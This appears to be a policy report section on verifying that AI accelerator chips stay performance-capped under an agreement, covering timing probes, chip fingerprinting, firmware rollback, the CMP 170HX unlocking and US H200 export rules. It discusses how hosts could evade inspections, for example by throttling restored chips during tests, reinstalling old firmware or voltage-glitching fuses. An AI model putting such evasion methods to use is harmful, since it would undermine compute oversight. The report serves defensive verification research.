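To solve a hash puzzle, the chip must find an input whose hash is below a target number. It can do this only by trying many inputs, but the verifier can check a solution with a single hash. The version in the experiment uses a hash function that needs a megabyte of memory for each attempt, so ordinary processors and specialised hashing chips have less of an advantage.

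A sequential delay function consists of steps that the chip must do one after another. Starting from a number g, the chip squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this T times:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten the chain. They can only run more chains in parallel, and the experiments ran up to 256 chains at once. The chip returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the answer without repeating all the squarings.

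In the matrix puzzle, the chip generates two matrices from a seed, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is below the target, the chip returns the product, and the verifier tests it with Freivalds' check. Otherwise the chip derives a new seed and tries again. The memory residency probe is the timing test described earlier, which uses 60 gigabytes of random data.

Running language models alongside the probes delayed the answers, and larger models delayed them more. The sequential probe was slowed mainly by work on the ordinary cores, and the matrix puzzle mainly by work on the matrix units. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the 60 gigabytes out of the H100's memory, which delayed the residency probe's answer.

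The decision rule tests for a minimum rate. If λ is the number of probes the chip completes each second and λ_min is the lowest acceptable rate, the verifier accepts the chip when the average time per probe is at most 1/λ_min. A puzzle can take much longer than average through bad luck, so the paper also gives a more careful rule for the total time S of n puzzles:

accept if S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2λ_min) + n × t₀

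Here α is the share of just-adequate chips that the verifier is willing to reject by mistake, t₀ is the network delay per puzzle, and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. With 20 puzzles, a required rate of one puzzle per second, α of 5% and no network delay, the time limit is 27.9 seconds. A chip that solves exactly one puzzle per second takes 20 seconds on average and passes 95% of the time. A chip at 72% of the required rate would pass slightly more than half the time, so the verifier needs many more puzzles to get a precise result.

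To enforce a cap, the verifier would have to reverse the rule and look for chips that are too fast. In the same example, it could flag any chip that solved 20 puzzles in less than 13.3 seconds, which would include 5% of chips running at exactly one puzzle a second. A fully restored H200, more than six times as fast, would take about 3 seconds if its host let it run freely. But the host could slow it down, so slow answers don't prove that a chip can't run faster.

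Monfared and colleagues argue that timing and memory delays can indicate how heavily a chip is working even without trusted firmware, and that this could support later monitoring schemes. They don't claim cryptographic proof of what the chip has done. They set no formal thresholds for particular chips, measured no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and leave open how an opponent might adapt.

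### Can a fingerprint identify the tested chip?

A memory request takes longer to cross a chip than to reach a nearby part of it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used these delays to map five rented chips without administrator rights or the manufacturer's help. Their program runs on one multiprocessor at a time and counts the clock cycles taken by a series of memory reads, each of which starts only when the last has finished. The results form a table with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each region of memory. The paper's certificate is a small file that anyone can check without a GPU, containing hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of the table, along with evidence of the chip's location from network delays.

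The maps differed clearly between generations of data-centre chips. The H200's 132 multiprocessors fell into two halves of 66, and a read from the other half took 31 more cycles. The B200 consists of two dies, which appeared as two groups of 74 multiprocessors, and reads between them took 30 more cycles. The older V100 had no such division. The maps were also stable, typically varying by 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell graphics card.

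A timing map can show that the chip in the rack is the one that was tested only if maps differ between chips of the same model. The certificate study separated an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) used a similar method on two L40s and told them apart every time. The two chips had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns of delay across the multiprocessors had a correlation of only 0.63.

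Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested more chips with a different kind of fingerprint. Their program makes a chip's multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which small manufacturing differences affect. The verifier supplies a seed that changes the delays before each race, so a host can't replay an old result. Among 24 H200s, a single run of about 2.9 seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

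An inspector could record such fingerprints when testing the chips in a laboratory, then run the program again after the host installs the chips. Even a host that had extracted a chip's signing key couldn't produce the right fingerprint with a different chip, unless it could simulate the original quickly enough. Tee and Happel haven't ruled out such a simulation, or yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

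A matching fingerprint also wouldn't prove that the chip being tested is still capped. A host could pass the request from an uncapped chip to the registered one, so the inspector would need the same precautions as for relayed reports. And if the host removed the cap from the registered chip itself, the fingerprint might still match, because the silicon would be the same. Tee and Happel warn that an overclocked chip could finish the calculation early, and that the time saved could hide a change of location. A chip with its cap removed would have that extra time without overclocking.

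### Can a map reveal reactivated units?

Manufacturers switch off faulty or surplus multiprocessors, and the pattern varies from chip to chip. The L40, for example, uses 142 of the 144 on its die. Alpay and Başaran think the choice of disabled units, together with manufacturing variation, is the most plausible reason their two chips had different maps. On an H100 with 114 active multiprocessors, *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) found that the positions of four depended on which units Nvidia had disabled on that chip.

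Reactivated units could therefore change a map, most simply by adding rows. Going by its core count, the H20 has about 78 active multiprocessors, compared with 132 on the H100, so an H20 map with 90 rows would prove that something had changed. But the program can map only the units that the firmware makes available. If the firmware hid the reactivated units during the test, the map might look the same, since the remaining units would be in the same places.

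A program can also miss some of a chip's multiprocessors, depending on how it counts them. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) examined an H100 with 132 multiprocessors, using jobs that need groups of four or eight. Only 120 could take part at any one time, and only 124 took part across all the runs. The software also presented the multiprocessors as 12 groups, although the chip has eight physical clusters, so a verifier couldn't read the physical layout directly from the groups.

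A map could change even if no disabled unit has come back into use. Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual multiprocessors from detailed timings on an idle L40. When the same chip was under load, the program was right only 8.5% of the time, although each multiprocessor's average delay had hardly changed. After retraining under load, it was right 91.4% of the time. A verifier would need to compare maps under the same conditions, and to measure on trial chips how much a map changes when a unit comes back into use. None of these studies made that comparison.

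Caps that don't change the number of units are even harder to detect this way. The probe reads memory and does no matrix arithmetic, so a limit on the matrix units wouldn't appear in the map. Alpay and Alpay state that their certificates do not prove that firmware is intact, and that a host can refuse to run the program. An agreement could treat refusal as a violation, but the program would still get its cycle counts and multiprocessor numbers from the chip, and false firmware might alter them.

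### Filling the chip with set work

A verifier could also try to keep a chip so busy that little capacity is left for anything else. If C is the highest rate the chip can reach, and r is the rate at which it completes work set by the verifier, then

capacity left for the host = C − r

A minimum rate is useful here. An uncapped H200 might sustain 693 trillion operations a second, or 70% of its peak. The verifier would give the chip 589 trillion operations of set work every second, leaving the host with 104 trillion, the rate of a correctly capped chip in the earlier examples. As long as correct answers keep arriving at that rate, the host can't use the same capacity for its own models.

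The calculation fails if a downgraded chip has hidden capacity. A verifier that believes C is 104 trillion operations a second might set 94 trillion and expect 10 trillion to remain. If the cap is missing, 599 trillion remain. Set work therefore makes more sense as a substitute for a cap, on chips that both sides accept are running at full speed. A host would find it difficult to understate C by much for an uncapped H200, because many independent buyers can benchmark one.

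Small errors in C still matter, because any capacity left out of C goes entirely to the host. If better cooling raised the H200's sustained rate by 10%, to 762 trillion operations a second, the host would have 173 trillion instead of 104 trillion, two thirds more than the agreement allowed.

The matrix puzzle could supply the work while leaving the verifier little to check. Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows and, at one setting, a target that takes 1,024 multiplications to reach on average. That is about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for each product the verifier has to check. At 589 trillion operations a second, a chip would find a solution about every two minutes. Solution times vary randomly, so estimating the chip's rate to within about 10% would take around 100 solutions, or more than three hours. Easier puzzles would give a quicker estimate but more products to check. The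 verifier would also need to occupy the ordinary cores and the memory, which the matrix puzzle leaves partly free.

The main drawback is the electricity the tests use. In ten-minute trials, Monfared and colleagues ran the continuous probes alongside language models and found that the probes raised power draw, took up memory and noticeably reduced the models' output. If 100,000 chips each drew 700 watts and spent 85% of their time on set work, that work alone would use about 60 megawatts, or some 520 gigawatt-hours a year. A real cap would limit the chips without wasting this electricity.

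Filling memory adds much less overhead. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so storing 61 gigabytes of the verifier's random data would leave the host with 80, the same as an H100. The residency probe could check at random times, up to two minutes apart, that the data was still there. In the trials, the probe added almost no power draw and hardly slowed the language models. The memory also sits in stacks separate from the logic die, so its total size may be easier to establish than the die's top speed.

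The supply-current monitor that Kimpson tested could check set work without relying on the chip's answers. A verifier that chose the set work could run it on a trusted chip beforehand and record the current it draws, which would avoid the risk of a host corrupting the recordings. But the monitor would also have to recognise the host's permitted work, and recordings from one chip might not be valid for another.

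The work set to keep the chip busy would waste less electricity if it were useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest that puzzles could verify declared cryptocurrency mining, and that researchers might later develop similar proofs for other work, including AI. For a cap, the verifier would need to choose the calculations or know exactly what they were for. Otherwise, a host could submit its own model training as the set work.

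## Can a chip that passed the test be restored later?

Even if a chip really is capped on the day of the inspection, the host might restore it later, since the host keeps the chip and months may pass before the next visit. Whether the cap lasts that long depends mainly on where it is implemented. A host can undo some caps by installing a different driver, while getting past others would require replacing the chip.

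### Five kinds of cap, from weakest to strongest

A driver setting is the weakest cap. The host can change the setting or install another driver within minutes, without touching the chip.

The host can change some firmware settings, often including clock speeds, with an ordinary command. A cap that relies on such a setting is hardly stronger than one in the driver. If the firmware accepts no such command, the host has to replace the firmware itself to remove the cap, and the chip may reject the replacement.

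A cap that relies on firmware to read a fuse is only partly permanent. For example, a blown fuse might mark a chip as an export model. At start-up, the firmware reads the mark and lowers the clock speeds or leaves some of the memory unused. The mark stays, but the chip would run at full speed with firmware that skipped this check.

A fuse can also control circuitry directly, for example by keeping a group of cores switched off whatever the firmware does. The host then has to attack the hardware to turn them back on, which could work because the cores are still on the die.

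A cap is strongest when the hardware needed to exceed it is missing. If the manufacturer never put the extra matrix units on the die, there is nothing to restore. A package with fewer memory stacks is nearly as safe, because adding a stack requires a specialised factory. Parts that plug in, such as the switches and cables between servers, are much easier to replace, so a verifier that removed them would have to make sure the host couldn't get new ones.

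A benchmark gives a low result while any of these caps is in place, and a high one after the chip is restored if the host lets it run freely. The signed reports vary more with the kind of cap than benchmark results do. The table assumes reports like those Nvidia's chips produce today.

| Cap | What undoes it | Report before restoration | Report after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver setting | A different setting or driver | Valid, with no sign of the cap | The same, if the chip's firmware is the same |
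| Firmware setting | A command, or different firmware | Valid; identifies the firmware but may not show the setting | The same after a command; a different hash after a change of firmware |
| Fuse read by firmware | Firmware that skips the check, or a flaw in the approved firmware | Valid; the fuse may affect the attested values | A different hash with new firmware; possibly the same if the host used a flaw |
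| Fuse that cuts off circuitry | A physical attack on the chip | Valid; the fuse may affect the attested values | Different only if the report covers the fuses that changed |
| Missing parts | New parts or a new chip | Valid, with no readable list of parts | A different identifier if the host replaced the whole chip |

The caps that are easiest to remove are also the easiest to put back. A host could lift a driver limit the day after an inspection and reapply it the day before the next one, and neither the benchmark nor the attestation report would show the change at either inspection. Restoring performance by altering fuses is harder, and it leaves a permanent change in the chip that a later inspection could find. A verifier therefore has a better chance of discovering a difficult restoration than an easy one.

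The strongest caps have to be installed at the factory. For chips already in data centres, the two sides could readily agree on driver and firmware settings, but they could use fuses only if the manufacturer had left suitable ones unblown and provided a way to blow them. A state that hopes to get its fast chips back if the agreement collapses would also prefer a weaker cap because it is easier to reverse, which is also why the other side would distrust it.

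### Reflashing and the defences against it

A host can overwrite the VBIOS stored on an Nvidia card and change the driver-supplied firmware just by installing a different driver version. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing in which an attacker can do both.

The signature checks at start-up are the main defence, preventing a host from simply writing its own firmware or deleting the cap from Nvidia's.

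But every firmware version the manufacturer has ever signed still has a valid signature. This is a particular problem for a cap on existing chips. The firmware an H200 ran before the agreement was genuine and had no cap, so if the manufacturer delivered the cap as a firmware update, the host might remove it by reinstalling the earlier version.

A rollback counter prevents the owner from reinstalling older, uncapped firmware. Each firmware version carries a security number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept, preferably in fuses so that the number can only rise. If versions numbered 1 to 4 have no cap and the capped version is number 5, a chip that has raised its minimum to 5 rejects the older versions even though their signatures are valid. The verifier has to confirm that the minimum went up, because some designs let the owner install an update without raising it.

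The update and the counter take effect only once the host installs the new version. Scher and colleagues point out that chip owners could choose not to update their firmware. An inspector would therefore have to watch the installation or require a signed report that identifies the new version.

When a firmware version turns out to be flawed, the manufacturer can revoke it, and the verifier then rejects any report that lists it. The chip may still be able to run that version, so a host could use it between inspections and switch back to an approved one before the next report. A rollback counter would make the chip itself block the revoked version, but the host would have to accept updates that it may not trust.

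Manufacturers can also write-lock the firmware's storage so that software on the server can't overwrite it. If the storage is a separate component on the circuit board, a host with physical access could still replace that component, so storage inside the main chip is safer. In either case, the signature check should still run at every start, because the lock protects only the stored copy.

### When approved firmware has a flaw

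Genuine firmware can still contain mistakes. Suppose the approved firmware limits the clock but fails to check one type of command properly, and the host finds that this command can raise the limit. The firmware's hash would still be correct after the host raised the limit, because the chip calculated that hash while loading the firmware. Reports signed before and after the change could therefore have identical attested values, although the chip would be several times faster.

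An update can repair such a flaw once the manufacturer knows about it, and a rollback counter then stops the chip from loading the flawed version again. The verifier is exposed until someone finds the flaw and reports it, and a host that benefits from the flaw will not report it. If the flaw is in the chip's read-only memory, no update can remove it. A cap is safer if a separate circuit enforces it and locks the limit at start-up, so that a firmware error can't change it later.

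Sometimes the manufacturer itself removes the cap. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the mining limiter on its RTX 3060 graphics card, according to AleksandarK's *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU*. The driver was genuine, so a signature check would have accepted it.

AleksandarK relays a report that Nvidia then prepared a revised chip with a new identification number, so that drivers could recognise the new cards and limit them. That could help only with cards Nvidia had not yet sold. Owners of the first version could keep using the driver released by mistake for as long as it worked. Under an arms-control agreement, a manufacturer that favoured the host could release such a driver on purpose and call it an accident.

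### The 2026 restoration of the CMP 170HX

The best-documented case of a cap being removed is the CMP 170HX mining card, which Nvidia sold with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory. *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that software alone had raised the 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte version to 40.

A user of Nvidia's developer forum posted July measurements of eight restored cards in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. The 32-bit rate for fused multiply-adds had risen from 0.39 to 12.6 trillion operations a second. That is almost exactly what the card's 4,480 original cores should manage, so the restoration had removed the limit on this instruction without enabling more cores. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, the cards reached 163 to 171 trillion operations a second, depending on the format,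 so a 2021 mining card exceeded the H20's theoretical peak of 148 trillion.

Some limits remained. The cards multiplied 8-bit integers at only 44 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of their 16-bit rate, whereas an A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The link to the server still carried only about one gigabyte a second. A verifier that tested only 8-bit arithmetic or only the link would have concluded that the caps were intact.

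In November, an engineer who publishes as Kate went further. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes a hardware weakness that let her change the chip's fuses. Ernicke's article *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, on the German site ComputerBase, reports that nine of Kate's ten cards then had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the tenth had 64. The next table compares the 8-gigabyte card at each stage with an A100.

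| | As sold | Software restoration | Hardware restoration | 80 GB A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine cards, 64 GB on one | 80 GB |
| Active multiprocessors | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
| Link to the server | Limited | Still limited | PCIe 4.0 | PCIe 4.0 |
| NVLink | Off | Off | On | On |

Kate also says the video and image decoders can be restored, along with a feature that divides one chip among several users, but she had not tested these. Other owners had reproduced her result by early December, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

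The two restorations remove caps at different places in the ranking. The software restoration is reversible, while restoring the last 16 gigabytes and the additional cores requires a permanent change to the hardware, as Popular AI explains. A single card can have caps of several strengths, so a verifier has to assess each one separately. Memory size, for instance, turned out to be mostly a software limit on this card.

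Kate's claim that her cards reach about 1.2 times the performance of an A100 is less certain than the memory figures. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, reports early 16-bit scores roughly 18% above a standard A100, but Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the comparison rests on a single benchmark. The card has 11 to 17% more active multiprocessors than an A100, so a similar advantage is plausible for work limited by arithmetic speed, but other work may gain less.

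Nvidia's reason for disabling so much is also unclear. Tom's Hardware says the cards were made from defective chips or chips that fell short of the A100's quality standard. Ernicke thinks the limits could be due to manufacturing faults, a wish to separate two markets, or both. Nearly all the memory on Kate's cards worked, and she tested it with heavy traffic and real AI programs. But ten cards from one owner are a small sample, and cards that run a program well for a few days may not do so for years.

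Kate's published system listing shows 80 gigabytes of memory on each of two cards, but the device number is the one the forum thread gives for the 8-gigabyte mining card. An inspector who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong.

### How far the case applies to other chips

The mining card was easier to restore than a chip under an arms-control agreement would be. Nobody inspected it, so its owners could solder openly and risk ruining a card. Ernicke says the work takes between one and 48 hours per card. At an average of one day, a host with 100 workbenches would need 100 days to restore 10,000 chips, and would have to take each chip out of service. An inspector with access to the site would have a fair chance of noticing, especially if the chips had seals.

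Nvidia also had less reason to spend money on the cap than a manufacturer that expected a state to attack it. No treaty depended on the card. Nvidia wanted to sell miners a cheap product without losing A100 sales, and a few owners restoring old cards five years later probably cost it little.

However, those five years are weak evidence of how strong the caps were. The card was cheap, and few people had a reason to attack it until a shortage made memory expensive. In the forum thread, users put its price at $150 to $200 before the software restoration became public and over $1,000 afterwards. A state would have a motive from the first day and better laboratories than an enthusiast whose custom circuit board, according to Leong, cost $8 to $10.

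Nvidia first introduced confidential computing for its accelerators with Hopper, so newer chips have defences that the mining card lacks. Some security fuses help determine the key that signs an H100's reports, so if a host changed one of them, the key would no longer match the chip's certificate. A verifier might detect a change like Kate's by requesting a report.

However, a fuse that switches off cores may not be one of these. The memory repairs described earlier do change a Hopper chip's attested values, so restoring a memory channel might also change them. A successful physical attack on the fuse circuits in Hopper or Blackwell might therefore leave evidence in the report, but this doesn't show that the circuits would withstand such an attack.

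### Nvidia's promise about the A800

Nvidia made a stronger claim about the A800, a chip that it did design around an export rule. The 2022 chip was an A100 for the Chinese market with its chip-to-chip links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, because the new US rule restricted rates of 600 and above. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the spokesperson attributed this to the A800 hardware.

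Taken literally, the statement rules out a limit that the host can lift with a driver or new firmware. The cap would have to come from a fuse that acts directly on the links or from missing connections, and the spokesperson did not say which. HotHardware guessed at the time, in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, that Nvidia had used a lock like its mining limiter, which would be much weaker. The word "programmed" also leaves open what a host could do by altering the hardware.

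The mining card gives some reason to check the promise, because it shares the A800's silicon design and Kate got NVLink working on cards Nvidia sold without it. Her result doesn't show that anybody could restore an A800, because the A800's limit may be in a different place and may be much harder to remove.

A verifier could find out more by picking chips at random and giving its own engineers several months to try to remove the cap. If they succeeded, the cap would offer no protection against a state. A failure would be less conclusive, because the host might have better engineers or more time, but it would still be better evidence than a spokesperson's assurance.

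### What a host can gain between two tests

Even a restoration that the next inspection is certain to discover can be worthwhile, because the host keeps whatever it computed in the meantime. The gain is

extra operations = number of chips × (restored rate − capped rate) × utilisation × time

Take 10,000 hypothetical chips capped at 148 trillion operations a second. The day after an inspection, the host restores them all to the H200's 989.5 trillion, and it runs them at 40% utilisation until the next inspection 30 days later. Each chip gains 841.5 trillion operations a second at its peak, and 30 days are 2,592,000 seconds, so

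10,000 × 841.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁴

The gain is nearly nine times the 10²⁴-operation limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. It also exceeds the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that they list for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If the inspector finds the restored chips on day 30 and has them capped again, the host may already have a trained model, which is much easier to copy and hide than a data centre.

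The proposed limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³ operations. The time needed to perform that many operations depends on how many chips the host restores.

| Restored chips | Extra operations in 30 days | Time to gain 10²³ | Time to gain 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| 10,000 | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 hours | 3.4 days |
| 100,000 | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 50 minutes | 8 hours |

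Monthly tests could therefore keep the gain from 1,000 restored chips just under the limit for new training runs, but 10,000 chips would need a test every three days. Nobody could take so many chips to a laboratory that often. The verifier would need something that stays with the chips, such as a power meter or, in future designs, the signed record of each chip's highest rate.

These figures hold only if the restored chips can sustain 40% utilisation. If the agreement also capped the links between chips, and those caps held, a large training run might spend most of its time waiting for data. A host that restored only the chips' arithmetic speed would then gain less than the table shows, which is another reason to cap more than one quantity.

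Even 10,000 correctly capped chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in just under 20 days at 40% utilisation, compared with just under three days for the restored ones. The cap gives the verifier more time to notice a forbidden run, and restoring the chips removes most of that time.

The acceptable interval between tests would probably shrink over the years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. They propose restricting the research behind this trend. If the trend continued anyway and the parties lowered their limits to match, the 3.4 days for 10,000 chips would fall to just over one day after a year.

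Small sites raise a different problem because nobody would test their chips. Scher and colleagues propose limiting each unmonitored site to 16 H100-equivalents, including a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on total memory. A site with 160 mining cards of 8 gigabytes each would just meet the memory limit, and the cards' arithmetic rate as sold would be well under the limit. If the cards were restored to 80 gigabytes each, the site would have ten times the permitted memory.

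## How many chips must be tested, and what does US law already require?

A verifier that can't test every chip in a large data centre has to test a sample and infer the condition of the rest. US export law already allows sampling for AI chips sold to China, but it requires only one test, before export, and the chips it mainly concerns run at full speed.

### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department normally refused licences to send chips like the H200 to China. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP (the export-control score for arithmetic performance) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits.

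The exporter has to state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, as well as its peak power draw at maximum TPP. An independent laboratory must then confirm that the chip doesn't exceed the first four figures, but the rule doesn't require it to confirm the power draw. A confirmed maximum would be useful because inspectors could later compare it with the power the chip draws in service.

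The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and be free of control by any company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It can't own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. It must review every shipment, but it can do so by testing a representative sample that it chooses. The exporter picks the laboratory, and the Bureau can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

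Other conditions limit who can use the chips and how many can be exported. Exports of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker has sold for use in the United States, and the product must have been on sale there when the rule came out. A new slow version made only for China would therefore not qualify. The laboratory checks that an ordinary product is no faster than its maker says, which is a different task from checking that a cap is in place.

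### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't specify a test method. TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak, and the rule doesn't specify how a laboratory should compare a measured rate with that peak. If the laboratory scored the measured rate, an H200 that achieved 70% of its peak would get about 11,100 instead of the stated 15,832. A chip with a peak 40% higher than stated could then pass by also achieving 70% of its peak. For memory and interconnect bandwidth, the rule specifies which traffic counts but not whether the laboratory should use rated or measured figures.

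This matters most for the MI325X, an AMD chip that the rule also names. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, gives it a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the ceiling of 21,000. Benchmark results for chips of the same model can differ by more than that, so a benchmark can't show whether a chip is above or below the ceiling. The laboratory would have to establish the number of working units and the highest clock speed, probably from AMD's documents.

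The US rule does not require attestation or set a minimum sample size. A handful of tests is enough to detect that a manufacturer has misstated the speed of a whole model, because every chip would be affected. Finding a few faster chips mixed into a large batch takes hundreds of tests.

The rule also does not require any test after export. The Bureau promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what exporters certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. It could measure chips later, but the rule does not require Chinese buyers to admit inspectors.

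### The government's case and its critics

The government defends the rule mainly on commercial and strategic grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also argued that the sales would keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). The Bureau's announcement describes the laboratory test as a check of "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance figures.

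The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objects that the conditions are strict as written but weak in practice. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the rule could let about 900,000 H200-equivalents into China, and argues that the Bureau has "almost zero leverage" once they arrive. The H200 has no switch that would let the United States turn it off. Threatening to refuse future sales also gives little leverage, because a company that has bought hundreds of thousands of chips in one deal may not need more.

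IAPS treats the laboratory requirement mostly as a way to collect money and doesn't assess the test method. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so testing it in the United States means importing it first, which triggers a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran (2026) give the same explanation in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. The tariff is narrow. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the two bands of TPP and memory bandwidth it covers, which closely fit the H200 and the MI325X.

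If the main purpose was to bring chips through US customs, the test didn't need to be strict, which may be why the rule gives so few details about how to run it. The lack of detail hardly matters for the H200, since many independent buyers have measured its speed. But if the same rule were applied to a downgraded chip, it would leave out most of what a verifier needs.

### What has happened since January

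Exports started slowly. A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler spoke of "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that deliveries picked up in August, but that most of each Chinese company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

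The Bureau had approved far more chips than Nvidia and AMD shipped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved sales "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips.

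Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October equal about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's revenue estimate. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne). At the same price, those would be worth about $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure.

It is also unclear how many of these chips were tested. The exporter has to give the Bureau the laboratory's name and address, but the rule doesn't require the exporter or the Bureau to publish them. The House committee's announcement names no laboratory and gives no test results.

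More is known about checks after export. In an interview that House committees published in December, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, said he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on whether authorised customers were using the H200s. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter also helped negotiate the licence conditions. He sent drafts to Chinese customers, asked whether they could comply, and passed their comments on to US officials. This consultation may have made the conditions more workable, but someone verifying a cap would not want the host to help decide how strict the inspection is.

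The disputes have mostly been about who gets the chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. In July, a Senate committee's defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block a licence (Forkast). The Bureau issued another rule in November. It mainly adds controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely and licence requirements for five more countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

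### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a host has restored a fraction f of the chips in a data centre, and a test catches a restored chip with probability d. A test of one randomly chosen chip finds a violation with probability fd, because the chip has to be a restored one and the test has to work. It finds nothing with probability 1 − fd. If n tests are independent, they all find nothing with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so

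probability of catching at least one restored chip = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips have been restored and the test never misses a restored chip, testing 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the test catches only one restored chip in five, testing 300 gives a 45% chance, and the verifier needs to test about 1,500 to get back to 95%. The number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the product of the fraction of chips restored and the probability that the test catches a restored chip.

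The next table applies this to 100,000 chips. All of them should run at the H20's arithmetic rate, but the host has restored some to the H200's.

| Restored chips | Arithmetic above the agreed total | Tests for a 95% chance, d = 1 | Tests for a 95% chance, d = 0.2 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 28% | 59 | 299 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 (1%) | 5.7% | 299 | 1,497 | No number is enough |
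| 100 (0.1%) | 0.6% | 2,995 | 14,978 | No number is enough |

The total number of chips makes little difference. Testing 300 chips gives about the same assurance for a million chips as for 100,000, if the same share has been restored. At a site with only 1,000 chips, ten of them restored, testing 300 different chips would do slightly better, finding at least one restored chip about 97% of the time.

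The right-hand column shows the results if a host slows down every restored chip whenever a test starts. In that case, testing all 100,000 chips would detect none of the restored ones.

The column for d = 0.2 may also be too optimistic. The formula assumes that the test fails on some chips and works on others, for instance because a hot rack hides the extra speed of a few. But chips in one data centre often run the same firmware, so a trick that fools the test on one chip will probably fool it on all of them. Suppose the verifier believes there is a 20% chance that the firmware won't recognise its benchmark. It will then catch either every restored chip it tests or none, and the formula becomes

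probability of catching at least one restored chip = 0.2 × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

With 1% of the chips restored, 300 tests now give a 19% chance of detection instead of 45%. Running 1,500 tests raises it only to 20%, and a larger sample can't raise it further. A verifier in this position should look for a different kind of test before running more of the same one.

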